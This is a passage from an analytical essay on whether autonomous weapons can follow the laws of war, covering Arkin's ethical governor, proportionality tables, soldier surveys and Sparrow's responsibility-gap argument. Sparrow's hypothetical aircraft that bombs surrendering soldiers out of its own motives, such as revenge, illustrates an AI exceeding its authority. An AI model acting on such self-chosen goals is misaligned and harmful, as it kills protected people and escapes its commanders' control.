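Many legal rules have exceptions, and better sensors cannot make up for a machine rule that leaves them out. The hospital constraint in Arkin's demonstration repeats the Geneva Convention's sentence that civilian hospitals "may in no circumstances" be attacked. The Convention's next article adds that a hospital can lose its protection if the enemy uses it for harmful acts outside its humanitarian duties, but only after the attacker has given a warning, with a reasonable deadline where appropriate, and the enemy has ignored it. The constraint omits this exception, so it is stricter than the law. It protects patients, but it would also prevent the weapon from attacking a hospital even if an enemy fired rockets from its roof throughout the war.

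Exceptions are awkward in ordinary logic because new premises never cancel an old conclusion. Take the rule

Hospital(*x*) → Forbidden(Attack(*x*))

Once the software has concluded that attacking hospital *w* is forbidden, the news that gunmen are firing from it changes nothing. If a programmer adds a second rule that permits the attack, the result is a contradiction. The obvious repair is to write the exception into the rule:

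Hospital(*x*) and not Forfeited(*x*) → Forbidden(Attack(*x*))

The prover now has to establish that the hospital *w* has not forfeited its protection before it can derive the ban, and no robot can prove that nobody is firing from any of two hundred windows. In the method of Bringsjord and colleagues, the hospital is still safe because a robot that cannot prove an action is permitted has to stop and ask. The governor reaches a similar result by treating every assertion missing from its blackboard as false, so it treats the hospital as protected until some source reports that it has forfeited its protection.

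Logicians call this second approach negation as failure, because the software treats whatever it cannot establish as false. Answer set programming, which Gupta and colleagues used for deontic logic, works this way and also handles exceptions to exceptions. Under one such exception in the Convention, keeping small arms that staff have taken from wounded soldiers and not yet handed over does not count as a harmful act, so the hospital remains protected.

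The right default depends on the symbol, though. Assuming that a hospital has not forfeited its protection when no report says it has keeps the patients safe, but assuming that a building is not a hospital because no report identifies it as one exposes them to attack. A designer therefore has to decide for each symbol whether missing information should count as true or false, and one wrong choice among hundreds might go unnoticed.

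Arkin, writing in a collection published by the United Nations disarmament office (UNODA, 2017), listed the difficulties that researchers acknowledge in encoding ethical rules. The rules are abstract, their conditions are imprecise, the actions they require are vague, and they often conflict in particular cases. Logicians have made progress with conflicts, as the hospital example shows, but much less with imprecision. Somebody still has to decide how long a "reasonable" deadline is for a hospital with 300 patients, some on ventilators, while rockets are being fired from its roof.

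### What counts as excessive

Proportionality depends on an imprecise comparison. Protocol I forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Both the harm and the advantage are judged by what was expected before the attack, so an unlucky result does not by itself make an attack unlawful. The advantage must come from the attack itself and cannot be a vague hope of winning the war sooner.

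Arkin's prototype reduced the comparison of military advantage with civilian harm to a table of target priorities and levels of collateral damage. A target's priority is a poor substitute for the military advantage of attacking it. Destroying a bridge may bring a great advantage on the evening before an enemy advance and almost none two days later, once the enemy has crossed it. The expected advantage also depends on the chance of success. A Hellfire missile is much less likely than a GBU-12 bomb to destroy a convoy, so its expected advantage is much smaller, but the governor would use the same row of the table to judge the same expected deaths from either weapon.

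*Wishful Mnemonics and Autonomous Killing Machines*, a 2013 article against such weapons, recalls the computer scientist Drew McDermott's advice to give the parts of an AI program neutral names such as "G0034" and then see whether anyone still believes that the program understands. The prototype has a variable called "military necessity", which under the name G0034 would just be a whole number from 1 to 5 that somebody typed in before take-off.

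The most troubling row is the one for the highest-priority targets. It permits attacks at every level of collateral damage, and the highest level, "high", has no upper limit. The table would therefore permit a bomb that would kill 400 people in an apartment building if planners had rated the target 5. The law does not allow unlimited civilian deaths for any class of target. The best case for such a row may be one that defenders of autonomous weapons have mentioned, mobile launchers with nuclear missiles, where millions of lives might be at stake. But even that case would justify a very high limit rather than no limit.

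A programmer could close the gap by changing the last entry to "no attack", but would then have to decide how many deaths separate "medium" from "high", which the law does not specify.

Behind the missing number is the question whether one can compare the two sides at all. A machine needs something like

forbidden if harm > *k* × advantage

where *k* is a rate of exchange between civilian lives and military gains. Any table like Arkin's contains such rates, whether or not its authors worked them out. Human Rights Watch's *Advancing the Debate on Killer Robots* (2014) argued that a machine able to put numbers on both sides would probably still be unable to balance them. The accepted legal standard is what a "reasonable military commander" would have done, and the report held that reasonableness involves moral judgement and escapes definition in advance.

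Human commanders have no agreed value of *k* either, but they still weigh expected civilian harm against military advantage. The Red Cross's commentary on Protocol I allows them a "fairly broad margin of judgment". This helps Arkin's case more than his critics admit, because the entries in a table would only have to fall within the range that reasonable commanders accept. But each entry would also apply to many attacks that nobody has imagined, and it may be outrageous for one of them even if it is reasonable for most.

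Sharkey distinguished an easy problem from a hard one. The easy problem is to reduce the harm by choosing a suitable weapon and aiming it well. If 200 children are in a school near the target, good software might reduce the deaths from 200 to 50. The hard problem is whether to attack in the first place. Sharkey thought that Arkin's claims for machines concerned only the easy problem. That is true of the governor's search for a release position. But the governor also uses the table to permit or block the attack, so it gives an answer to the hard problem too.

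Sharkey also criticized the governor for relying entirely on information from systems that others had yet to develop, so that it could not distinguish "a granny in a wheelchair" from a tank. This criticism is fair, and Arkin's group had stated the assumption openly. But Sharkey was wrong to add that the governor had no inference engine, since the prototype had a simple one.

Human Rights Watch examined Arkin's governor in its 2012 report. It called the design the most comprehensive available and noted that Arkin himself thought it too early to say whether such a mechanism would work. It concluded that robots would fail the tests of distinction, proportionality and military necessity even with a governor.

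The report illustrated proportionality with an autonomous aircraft that finds an enemy leader in a city. Civilian cars come and go, and a school bus may drive into the scene. The aircraft also has to weigh the value of killing the leader against the civilian deaths, and that value can change from one week to the next. The changing value is a much more serious problem than the traffic, because a computer can follow thirty cars more easily than a pilot can, but no sensor on the aircraft measures the value of a leader's death.

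Arkin said in an interview with Weng (2017), in *Technical challenges in machine ethics*, that the military necessity of a target "is assigned by a human being". The lawyers Schmitt and Thurnher (2013) defended autonomous weapons on the same ground in *Out of the Loop*, a reply to Human Rights Watch. They wrote that human operators would make the subjective judgements the law requires, though sometimes earlier than they do now.

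The main issue is how long before an attack the commander makes the decision. Human Rights Watch replied in 2014 that deciding to send a weapon differs from deciding to attack. A commander who launches an aircraft at dawn has to guess what it will find at noon and rely on the manufacturer's predictions of how it will behave. The delay hardly matters for a missile that flies for two minutes towards a known radar, but when an aircraft searches a province for eight hours, the stored priority may be out of date by the time the aircraft uses it.

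### How armed forces estimate civilian deaths

Armed forces already put numbers on civilian harm, with people making the decisions. American officers have long used software to predict the area that a weapon will damage, and Sharkey gives one program's name as "bugsplat". An instruction that the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff issued in 2009 reduces the method to five questions:

- Has the attacker positively identified the target?
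- Are there civilians or protected buildings within range of the weapon's effects?
- Could a different weapon or method reduce the harm and still accomplish the mission?
- If not, how many civilians will the attack probably kill or injure?
- Is that excessive in relation to the expected advantage, and does a more senior commander have to decide?

The governor's procedure closely resembles this one, including the search for a less destructive weapon, but they differ on the last question. In the American system, a high estimate sends the decision up the chain of command, and even when the estimate is low, a commander still judges whether the deaths would be excessive. But Arkin's table gives a final answer in every cell. His group could have added a third kind of entry, "ask", which would have brought the governor closer to Bringsjord and colleagues' rule that a robot must consult people in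 cases of doubt.

Referring decisions to a superior does not ensure restraint. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, air commanders needed Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld's approval for any strike likely to kill more than 30 civilians. They proposed more than 50 such strikes, and he approved them all.

The American method of making these estimates also leaves out people whom planners cannot know about in advance, such as pedestrians and passengers in passing cars. It would miss the taxi in Arkin's second scenario. An aircraft that watches the target until the last second could in principle count such people, so on this point a machine might improve on current practice.

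The war in Gaza offers a reported example of an army using a classifier together with a fixed limit on civilian deaths. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972, citing six intelligence officers, reported that the army had used a machine-learning system called Lavender to mark as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. A sample check had found the system right about nine times in ten. The officers said that in the first weeks of the war the army accepted 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant, and that they often spent about 20 seconds on a target before approving it. The army denied that it used AI to identify terrorists and described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence.

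Lavender was not an autonomous weapon, since people approved the strikes. If the officers' account is right, a governor could have done most of what those people did, which was to accept a label with a known error rate and compare a predicted number of deaths with a permitted one. A high limit allows many deaths whether an officer or a machine applies it.

### Arkin's narrow settings

Arkin never proposed to encode all the laws of war. He told Weng that this was impossible for now, and that designers should instead ask which laws matter in the few situations a robot will meet. Arkin (2015) named three suitable missions: clearing rooms, countering snipers and guarding a perimeter in the Korean demilitarised zone. He called the standard for such missions "bounded morality", meaning that a system has to meet moral standards only in the situations it was designed for. He also wanted to confine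 autonomous weapons to high-intensity wars between states, where they would meet fewer civilians than in counterinsurgency, and to have them fight alongside soldiers.

The restriction is sensible, and the arithmetic of the classifier supports it, but it excludes most of the wars American soldiers were fighting while Arkin did his research, including the war in Iraq, where the Haditha killings took place.

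The three missions ease the grounding problem to quite different degrees. In the demilitarised zone, a robot could identify targets mostly by location, because hardly anyone has an innocent reason to be there. Even so, somebody crossing the line at night may be a defector who wants to surrender. South Korea began testing sentry robots along the zone in 2010, with sensors that could detect a person two miles away by day. Soldiers decided whether to fire, though an engineering magazine reported that the robot also had an automatic mode.

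A sniper reveals himself by shooting, and sensors can trace a shot to a window. This ties the phrase "takes a direct part in hostilities" to an event that a microphone can detect. The danger is that the sniper leaves and somebody else comes to the window.

Room clearing is a strange choice, because it is hard to think of a setting where civilians and fighters are more closely mixed or where there is less time to check. Soldiers clear rooms in towns, where a family may be behind the next door, and a robot entering a room has about a second to tell a man with a gun from a man with a telephone.

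Human Rights Watch replied more generally that it feared a few lawful uses would make autonomous weapons acceptable everywhere. Armies had defended cluster munitions by describing strikes on military targets in empty deserts, but the weapons were then used in populated areas. A geographical limit would partly address this fear, since it is one of the few restrictions the governor can enforce reliably. The governor cannot check whether a war is between states or whether a battle counts as high-intensity, so commanders would have to keep to those restrictions themselves. Wars between states also endanger civilians. Much of the high-intensity war between Russia and Ukraine is being fought in and around towns where people still live.

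### Newer software

Researchers have continued to write these rules into software. In his 2017 paper for the United Nations collection, Arkin described work at the US Naval Postgraduate School on unmanned submarines that check their plans against constraints before and during a mission. The group tested this on searches where the vehicle had to stay out of forbidden regions, a rule as easy to ground as a kill zone. He also cited Welsh, who had extended the governor with deontic logic and applied it in new domains. Arkin thought use in battle was probably "a decade or two away".

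In 2023 Tomasz Zurek, Jonathan Kwik and Tom van Engers, who work on law and AI, proposed a control framework to keep a military device within the law on targeting. They gave the law more serious attention than it had received in the 2009 prototype, setting out the legal tests the system would have to apply and the variables it would need for each. The system is hypothetical. Their work clarifies what information a machine would need, which is useful to anyone reviewing a weapon, but perception software and people still have to supply the values of the variables.

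Arkin and colleagues later moved from single decisions to the weapon as a whole. Their paper on reliably ethical weapon systems, which draws partly on research funded by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, presents a method for describing how legally and ethically ready a system is for use. Readiness is probably a better starting point for an army than single decisions, because a system can be judged ready to guard a particular fence but not to enter a particular town.

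Meanwhile, machines have become much better at following targets. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) notes that increasingly autonomous systems have been used broadly in the war in Ukraine, in many roles. In March 2025, Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies reported that drone guidance software had raised the rate of successful attacks from 10–20% to 70–80%. The software guides a drone over the last part of its flight, when jamming often cuts the pilot's link.

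That is a very large gain in how often a drone reaches the target its operator chose, but it doesn't show how often the software would choose the right target by itself. A drone that locks onto a truck its pilot has marked doesn't need a symbol for "civilian". Judging a weapon by the standard of distinction would require separate error rates for fighters and civilians, measured in a place with a realistic mixture of both.

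## The argument that robots could be more humane than soldiers

Soldiers also shoot the wrong people, and some of them kill civilians whom they have correctly recognised as civilians. Arkin's moral case starts from this fact. He did not believe that a robot could be perfectly ethical in battle, but he was convinced that robots could eventually do better than soldiers. Arkin's *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, an article of 2010, sets out the argument, which comes down to six steps:

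1. Soldiers break the laws of war.
2. Fear, anger, revenge and self-preservation cause many of these violations.
3. A robot need have none of these.
4. A robot could therefore break the laws of war less often than soldiers do.
5. Fewer violations would mean fewer civilian deaths.
6. Researchers therefore ought to try to build such robots.

In notes for the radio programme The World, Arkin named two assumptions behind his research: that war is inevitable, and that armies will eventually use autonomous systems to fight it. Someone who rejects the second assumption, and thinks governments could still keep such weapons off the battlefield, may accept most of the argument but prefer a treaty to a research programme.

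### What soldiers in Iraq reported

Arkin's main evidence about soldiers came from a US Army survey. Harben (2007), in *Mental Health Advisory Team IV Findings Released*, reported that a team of army experts had questioned 1,320 soldiers and 447 marines in Iraq between August and October 2006. It was the first of these yearly surveys to ask about ethics. Among the findings that Arkin reproduced are these:

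- About 10% said they had mistreated non-combatants, which meant needlessly damaging property or needlessly hitting or kicking someone.
- Fewer than half (47% of soldiers and 38% of marines) thought that troops should treat non-combatants with dignity and respect.
- Well over a third would allow torture to save a comrade or to get important information about insurgents.
- 17% thought that all non-combatants should be treated as insurgents.
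- 45% of soldiers and 60% of marines would not commit themselves to reporting a comrade who injured or killed an innocent non-combatant.

Officials told the Associated Press that the team had picked the units with the most exposure to combat, so the results do not describe American troops in general. The percentages are also less exact than they look. *Effectiveness of battlefield-ethics training during combat deployment* (Warner, Appenzeller and colleagues, 2011) reports on the same 1,320 soldiers. In its table, 13% had needlessly damaged property and only 44% would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent person, while the army's summary implies that 55% would.

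A more serious problem is that the mistreatment in the survey consisted of blows, kicks and damage to property. The survey did not measure how often soldiers killed people unlawfully, which is the only kind of violation an ethical governor could prevent. A robot that replaced a soldier on patrol would presumably not hit or kick anyone, but Arkin wanted robots to fight alongside soldiers rather than replace them.

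On killing, he cited a 1975 study of Vietnam veterans. It found that all the men who had been in heavy combat, a third of those in moderate combat and 8% of those in light combat had seen atrocities, or had committed or abetted the murder of non-combatants. Because these figures include witnesses, and several men may have seen the same murder, the study does not give a rate of killing either. Soldiers do commit war crimes, but testing the claim that robots would commit fewer requires a figure for soldiers, and neither study gives one.

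### Anger and orders

In the 2006 survey, soldiers with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to have mistreated non-combatants as those with low levels. This fits Arkin's account of the causes, although heavy fighting could have caused both the anger and the mistreatment. In a later survey, Warner and colleagues found that the frequency and intensity of combat were the strongest predictors of unethical conduct. Post-traumatic stress disorder did not predict it once they controlled for combat.

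Arkin's own list of explanations for war crimes includes revenge for heavy losses, frustration and the pleasure of killing. It also includes high turnover among commanders, poor training, unclear orders, a shortage of troops and pressure for a high body count. Using machines without emotions would leave several of these causes in place. An unclear order can become a badly written constraint, and a commander under pressure for a high body count can lower how certain the machine must be that a target is a combatant.

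A second list in the article, which Arkin took from the writer Hugo Slim, gives reasons why people kill civilians in war. It includes revenge and recklessness, but also ethnic cleansing, punishment to force a population to comply, looting, strategic usefulness, and the removal of people who might become fighters later. Arkin answered that such forms of thinking are "alien to current artificial intelligence efforts" and likely to remain so. That may be true, but many of the items on the list are policies, and a machine can carry out a government's policy without sharing the reasons for it.

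In the slides for a talk, *Ethical Restraint of Lethal Autonomous Robotic Systems*, Arkin (2014) asks how to avoid atrocities such as My Lai, Abu Ghraib and Haditha, and then adds Armenia, Cambodia and Rwanda, among others. In those last three cases, the people in power organised the killing. Heyns (2013), in *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions*, written for the United Nations, warned that states could use autonomous weapons to suppress domestic enemies and terrorise the population.

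Arkin replied that a robot should be able to refuse an unethical order. His ethical governor blocks attacks that its constraints forbid, but the government that owns the robot decides which constraints to store. Requiring two people to change the constraints guards against a rogue operator, but not against a ministry that wants them changed. Many human soldiers have carried out terrible orders, but a government that relies on soldiers at least needs thousands of people to cooperate.

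### Mercy

Emotions also stop people from killing. Human Rights Watch argued that people treat one another humanely because they feel compassion and empathy, and that machines without these feelings would have no motive for restraint. Its 2012 report had described such feelings as a check, in addition to the law, on killing civilians.

Arkin cited two sets of figures to show how hard it is to turn people into fighters. In US Army interviews from the Second World War, only 15% of the men had fired at enemy positions during an engagement, although 80% had had the chance. In a study of the Korean War, half the F-86 fighter pilots had never fired their guns. If the figures are right, they are also some of the best evidence of a widespread reluctance to kill, which a robot would not have. Historians have since cast serious doubt on the Second World War interviews, so neither side can rely on them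 heavily.

The more general difficulty is that the laws of war permit a great deal of killing. An army may lawfully shoot enemy soldiers who are asleep or running away, and it may cause civilian deaths that are not excessive. A soldier who lets a fleeing enemy go saves a life that the law did not require him to spare. A robot that never broke the law could therefore kill more people, including more civilians, than soldiers who sometimes break it and sometimes show mercy. Fewer violations would reduce total civilian deaths only if lawful civilian deaths rose by less than unlawful ones fell.

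Arkin's design partly addresses this problem, because an operator can call off any attack that the governor permits. A person can therefore still show mercy, as long as someone is watching and the radio link works.

### A machine that can afford to wait

Arkin's best point is that a robot doesn't need to protect itself. When a car fails to slow down at a checkpoint, a soldier has a few seconds to decide whether the driver is a bomber or just confused, and waiting may be fatal. A robot could wait, and if the driver was a bomber, the army would lose a machine. Arkin wanted to replace "shoot first, ask questions later" with "first do no harm", and an expendable robot makes this possible.

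The advantage depends on how the army programs the robot. In an early paper, Arkin and Moshkina described an autonomous robot as one that might use lethal force in support of its mission "or for the robot's own self-preservation". By 2010 Arkin held that self-preservation need not be a foremost drive, if it was a drive at all, though a commander with few robots left might want them to protect themselves.

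Remote operation also keeps soldiers out of danger, so this benefit does not require autonomy. Arkin himself cited news reports from 2010 that blamed drone crews for civilian deaths in Afghanistan. Those crews were in no physical danger, which suggests that people still make such mistakes when they don't fear for their lives. Arkin also worried that people who kill from a great distance become numb to it. This is a fair argument against remote control, but it is an odd reason to let a machine decide, since the machine feels nothing at all.

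His other reasons for optimism were these:

- Robots may have better sensors than people, including radar that sees through walls.
- They can combine information from many sources much faster.
- They need not suffer from "scenario fulfilment", the tendency of people under stress to fit new information to what they already believe. Arkin thought this had contributed to the *Vincennes* disaster.
- They could watch the soldiers around them and report violations.

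Soldiers can use better sensors too, and clear thinking would not have corrected the faulty radar tag on the *Vincennes*. Using robots as witnesses to misconduct is more promising, since so few soldiers said they would report a comrade, but a robot with a camera could do this unarmed.

Training soldiers was also a cheaper remedy for misconduct than building robots. In the winter of 2007–08, an American division in Iraq gave its troops a 60-to-90-minute training session in which officers showed clips from films such as *Platoon* and *Black Hawk Down* and led a discussion of each. Warner and colleagues compared anonymous surveys of one brigade before and after the training. The share who reported needlessly damaging property fell from 13.6% (54 of 397) to 5.0% (21 of 421), and the share willing to report a comrade for mistreating a non-combatant rose from 36% to 59%.

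The study had no untrained comparison group, and conditions in Iraq may have changed between the surveys. Soldiers who had just heard the right answers from their own officers may simply have repeated them. The result also does not show that training works as well on a soldier whose friend has just died. Even so, it counts against Arkin's view that it is unrealistic to expect normal people to follow the laws of war amid the horror of battle, "even when trained".

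### Better than soldiers, but where?

The claim that robots could be more humane than soldiers assumed abilities that no robot had in 2010, as Arkin acknowledged. In *Robots and respect*, the philosopher Sparrow (2016) agreed with the critics about wars fought among civilians, where a robot would have to interpret what it saw in context. For example, men in some places carry rifles as a matter of honour, and a tank in a playground may be there for children to climb on.

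But Sparrow thought the critics went too far in claiming that machines could never tell military from non-military targets. Submarines, combat aircraft, tanks and artillery look unlike most civilian objects, and few civilians are near a submarine. He wrote that the claim "simply looks false" in such settings, and that machines might even distinguish targets more reliably than people. Recognising a crippled warship that is no longer a threat would still be hard.

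This concession helps Arkin less than it might seem, because the Iraq survey, Haditha and Abu Ghraib are evidence about soldiers living among a population they have come to distrust or hate. Arkin wanted to keep robots out of such wars and use them in high-intensity fighting between states, where some forces, such as submarine crews, have few chances to take revenge on civilians. Robots may therefore be most capable of obeying the law in the settings where people break it least, and the survey provides no evidence of how often soldiers break it there.

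Sparrow also rejected Arkin's standard of comparing robots with human soldiers. A soldier who negligently kills two civilians for every ten combatants is not excused because other soldiers typically kill three. We demand that soldiers never attack civilians deliberately or negligently, even though we know that some will, and Sparrow argued that we should demand the same of machines before deploying them. On his account, Arkin's comparison works only for someone who thinks that the number of civilian casualties is all that matters.

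Sparrow's argument seems too strong. A commander who has to attack and can choose between two imperfect means is not making an excuse by choosing the less harmful one. Protocol I requires attackers to take feasible precautions in their choice of means to minimise civilian harm, which involves comparing the available options. The argument has more force against a robot that its makers expect to attack civilians by mistake, because sending it may be negligent. Being better than soldiers is a good reason to choose a weapon only if the weapon is otherwise lawful.

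### Cheaper wars

Even a robot that behaved better than any soldier could do harm by making governments more willing to go to war. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2013) repeated the United Nations report's warning that such weapons may "lower the threshold" for war. The ethicist Wallach argued that if a single leader started a war because he expected to lose none of his own troops, that would refute the claim that robotic weapons save lives in the long run.

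If robots reduced civilian deaths per war by 20%, a 25% increase in the number of similar wars would cancel the benefit. If they halved the deaths, the number of wars would have to double. Wallach's single war could therefore cancel the benefit only if the war were large or the benefit small, but either is easy to imagine.

Whether robots would cause more wars is much harder to establish. American presidents have used drones where they were unwilling to send many troops, which suggests that low risk encourages the use of force. But a drone strike may also replace something worse. Sparrow discussed a claim that people in Pakistan's tribal areas preferred drone attacks to operations by the Pakistani army, which destroyed far more. He did not think this preference amounted to consent, since both options came with a threat of death, but if the claim is true, it shows that more strikes need not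 mean more deaths. Sparrow shared the worry that robots would make war easier, but noted that it applies to remotely operated drones and other long-distance weapons as well, so it is not a special reason to ban autonomous ones.

Arkin's 2010 article dealt mostly with conduct during war and set aside the causes of war. In his 2014 slides, he listed a lower threshold for going to war among the reasons against autonomy. In an essay for experts, he wrote that there were good answers to this and other objections and referred readers to his earlier writings. The 2014 slides also list what was then driving military robotics: fewer soldiers per task, larger battlefields, longer reach and fewer friendly casualties. Arkin added that reducing violations "does not yet appear anywhere". If armies buy robots to lose fewer of their own people, fighting will probably become politically easier whether or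 not the robots are humane.

### Arkin's moratorium

Arkin was a more cautious advocate than his reputation suggests. He told The World that his research was for "the so-called war after next", and he accepted that public debate might end in an outright ban on autonomous weapons. In 2013 he supported Heyns's call for a moratorium, so that no one would consider deploying such weapons until they met international standards.

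Arkin opposed an immediate ban on autonomous weapons. He argued that it would be premature because nobody yet knew whether the technology could protect civilians better than soldiers do. He also argued that it would be hard to enforce, citing Pope Innocent II's 1139 ban on the crossbow and implying that it had failed. In 2015 he added that he was "not averse to a ban" if researchers proved unable to reduce civilian casualties.

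Arkin wrote in 2015 that he supported a moratorium on "development and deployment" until robots could outperform soldiers. A literal halt to development would stop the research needed to find out whether they can, so he presumably meant that laboratories would continue their research while armies waited. That position is reasonable, but he set no deadline and no test for failure, so a government could always say that success needed a few more years.

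### What 430 people thought

*Lethality and Autonomous Systems* (Moshkina and Arkin, 2007) describes in detail the opinion survey that formed the first part of Arkin's army project. Respondents compared a human soldier, a robot under a soldier's control, and an autonomous robot that decides for itself when to use lethal force. Each respondent completed one of two online versions, which presented the three in opposite orders.

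The sample was badly skewed. Arkin's group advertised in robotics newsletters, at robotics conferences, through magazines including *The Economist* and *Der Spiegel*, and at Arkin's own talks. They also wrote to 268 state politicians in Georgia and Oregon, of whom 13 replied. Of the 517 people who responded, 430 gave usable answers. Of these, 54% had experience in robotics research, 89% were male, and 86% had a positive attitude towards robots. Among those who gave up, 43% stopped where the questions about the use of soldiers and robots in war began, and Arkin's group suspected that the subject made them uncomfortable. The people most opposed to killing by robots may therefore be missing from the sample.

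| Share who found it acceptable | Human soldier | Robot under a soldier's control | Autonomous robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | 91% | 93% | 85% |
| Crowd control | 78% | 54% | 30% |
| Average of six roles | 85% | 73% | 51% |
| Average of four situations that involve killing | 68% | 56% | 33% |

The last row comes from questions that mentioned taking human life, and acceptance was lower there for all three. For the autonomous robot, 56% found killing unacceptable. On other questions:

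- 66% wanted higher ethical standards for robots than for soldiers, 32% the same standards, and 2% lower ones.
- 59% thought it acceptable for a robot to refuse an unethical order, and 16% strongly disagreed.
- 69% thought that robots would make wars easier to start, and 5% thought they would make them harder to start.
- 67% saw a risk to civilian lives as a significant concern, while 53% saw saving civilian lives as a significant benefit. Respondents could choose both.

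Moshkina and Arkin said that their sample did not represent the population, so these percentages are not estimates of public opinion. The differences between columns are more trustworthy than the percentages themselves, because the same people judged all three cases. Even a group that liked robots clearly distinguished between a robot that a soldier controls and one that decides to kill. Among the 116 respondents with no background in robotics, policy or the military, only 25% accepted the autonomous robot in the situations that involved killing.

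The authors read the answer about refusal as a sign that ethical behaviour may matter more to people than human control. The question does not quite support this, because it described the order as unethical, so respondents did not have to consider a robot that wrongly refuses a lawful order. 69% of respondents expected robots to make wars easier to start, as did 62% of those with military experience. This is not evidence that robots have that effect, but it shows that people were aware of the objection in 2007.

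### What a fair comparison would need

Neither Arkin nor the critics discussed here measured how often autonomous weapons and soldiers break the laws of war in similar conditions. The army survey covered no robots, and the governor's simulations included no human pilots. The success rates of guided drones in Ukraine count hits, whether or not they were lawful. Armed forces may have records that would allow a comparison, but it is unclear whether anyone had made one by 2026.

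A fair test would give robots and soldiers the same kind of mission, with the same mix of fighters and civilians. It would count the times each held fire as well as the times each attacked, and it would record lawful civilian deaths separately. Independent investigators would have to examine the results on the ground.

A test of the robots would also have to be large, because serious violations are presumably rare. Suppose, for illustration, that soldiers unlawfully kill someone in one of every 1,000 engagements. A robot with the same rate would have about a 5% chance of completing 3,000 independent engagements without a violation, since 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. Testers would therefore need roughly 3,000 engagements without a violation to rule out luck at the usual 5% threshold, and a major change to the robot's software during the test might mean starting again.

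## Responsibility, refusal and moral judgement

Some critics would object to using a robot even if it completed such a test without a single violation. Several of their objections apply to any machine that decides to kill, so they give an army no reason to prefer a neural network to a theorem prover. Others apply specifically to written rules and therefore count directly against the proposals of the 2000s.

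### Who answers for the killing

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, described an aircraft with sophisticated artificial intelligence that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The aircraft has made no mistake. It has recognised the surrender and has reasons of its own for the attack, such as the cost of guarding prisoners or revenge for destroyed robots. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge. Sparrow asked whom to charge here, and argued that there is no fair answer:

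1. In a just war, somebody must be able to answer for each killing.
2. The more a weapon makes its own choices, the less its programmers and commander control them.
3. People cannot fairly answer for choices they do not control.
4. A machine cannot answer for its choices, because nobody can punish it.
5. When a sufficiently autonomous weapon chooses to kill, therefore, nobody can fairly answer for it, so using such a weapon is wrong.

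The philosopher Andreas Matthias had called this kind of situation a "responsibility gap" in 2004, in a paper on machines that learn.

Sparrow defended the first step by arguing that we treat our enemies "like vermin" if we kill them without anyone taking responsibility, and that their relatives are entitled to know who killed them and why. Courts also cannot punish war crimes without identifying the criminals. He accepted that every war includes accidental deaths for which nobody is to blame, but he objected to weapons that typically cause such deaths.

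Programmers are to blame if they were careless, for instance if they typed "more than" where the specification required "less than". But a careful manufacturer may have warned the army that the weapon sometimes attacks the wrong target, and an army that uses it anyway takes on the risk. If the weapon learns from experience, it may do things that its programmers could not predict or control. Sparrow compared blaming the programmers for this to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

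The commander is a more promising candidate. An officer who orders artillery fire accepts the risk that shells will land in the wrong place, and is responsible if they do. Sparrow agreed that this reasoning covers existing weapons, but he thought it unfair once a weapon really chooses its own targets, because a court would then punish the officer for the machine's decisions. Schieman disagrees in *The Soldier's Share*, arguing that our moral understanding of war is enough to assign blame for any wrongful killing by an autonomous weapon. That seems right for the aircraft in Sparrow's example. An officer is reckless to launch a bomber that might take revenge on prisoners, and its unpredictability makes the officer's fault worse. The officer has a much better excuse if the weapon worked well in years of testing and then failed in a way that nobody foresaw.

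Sparrow assumed that punishment must make the offender suffer in a way that could move us to sympathy. A machine that could suffer like this would be a moral person, so an army that used it to keep soldiers out of danger would only be replacing them with another kind of soldier. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* replies that there could be reasons to punish robots. Punishment seems unnecessary for preventing further harm, at least. In an interview with Reisener and Lehr (2012), *Wir müssten schon über ein alternatives Universum reden*, Matthias pointed out that reprogramming a machine reliably removes a particular fault, while five years in prison may not improve a person. He suggested that the law could treat some autonomous machines like companies, with insurance to pay for the damage. The insurance would compensate a victim's family, but it would not give them anyone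 to blame.

Sparrow compared future robot weapons to child soldiers, who make real choices but cannot fully answer for them. A robot with Arkin's governor is closer to an ordinary weapon, because it has no desire for revenge and its rules do not change during a mission. If it bombs surrendering soldiers, either someone omitted or disabled a prohibition, or the perception software failed to recognise the surrender. Sparrow's argument about autonomous killing has most force against machines that form their own goals. It gives anyone who builds autonomous weapons anyway a reason to prefer written rules to learned ones, because people can inspect written rules beforehand.

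### What a signature proves

In reply to Sparrow, Arkin and colleagues noted that people do not generally consider cruise missiles or Phalanx guns unethical, although these act partly on their own. They added that anti-personnel mines are objectionable because they cannot discriminate, whereas Sparrow thought mines were also wrong because nobody takes responsibility for who dies. For newer weapons, Arkin's group relied on the responsibility advisor's records, and wanted the people who write the rules of engagement and translate them into constraints to accept responsibility too. They admitted that it would be "naïve" to expect this to solve every problem.

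Suppose a captain accepts an obligation to attack enemy infantry in a kill zone. Six hours later, in blowing dust, the perception software fails to recognise raised hands, and the robot kills six men who are surrendering. The log records the names of the captain, the lawyer who wrote the rule and the programmer who translated it. If the captain had read a test report about failures in dust, the log is strong evidence of recklessness. If nobody knew about the problem, the three people it lists did their jobs properly.

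The captain's signature shows who accepted responsibility, but it gives the captain no more control over the software. Arkin and colleagues quoted Matthias's warning that it is unjust to blame people for machines they could not sufficiently control. They replied that the governor does not learn during a mission and that operators are told about any changed constraint before the next mission. This addresses the warning for the rules but not for perception software made of neural networks, and the error in the example was in perception.

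The captain would probably not be guilty of a war crime if the failure was unforeseeable. The state would still be responsible and might have to pay compensation, because Protocol I makes each party to a war answer for the acts of its armed forces. This would not satisfy Sparrow, who wanted particular people to answer for the deaths.

Sparrow thought that requiring a person to approve every shot would avoid the problem for a while, but he expected armies to drop the requirement as combat became faster and enemies attacked their radio links. He also noted that approval means less when the person relies on a machine's account of the target, as a pilot does when a display marks other aircraft as friend or foe. *The Ethics of Acquiring Disruptive Technologies* (Pfaff, 2020) describes how such reliance failed in Iraq. Software for planning convoy routes recommended a road with no recent attacks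 on record. There had been none because the road was so dangerous that convoys had stopped using it. A convoy followed the recommendation and came under attack, and American soldiers died.

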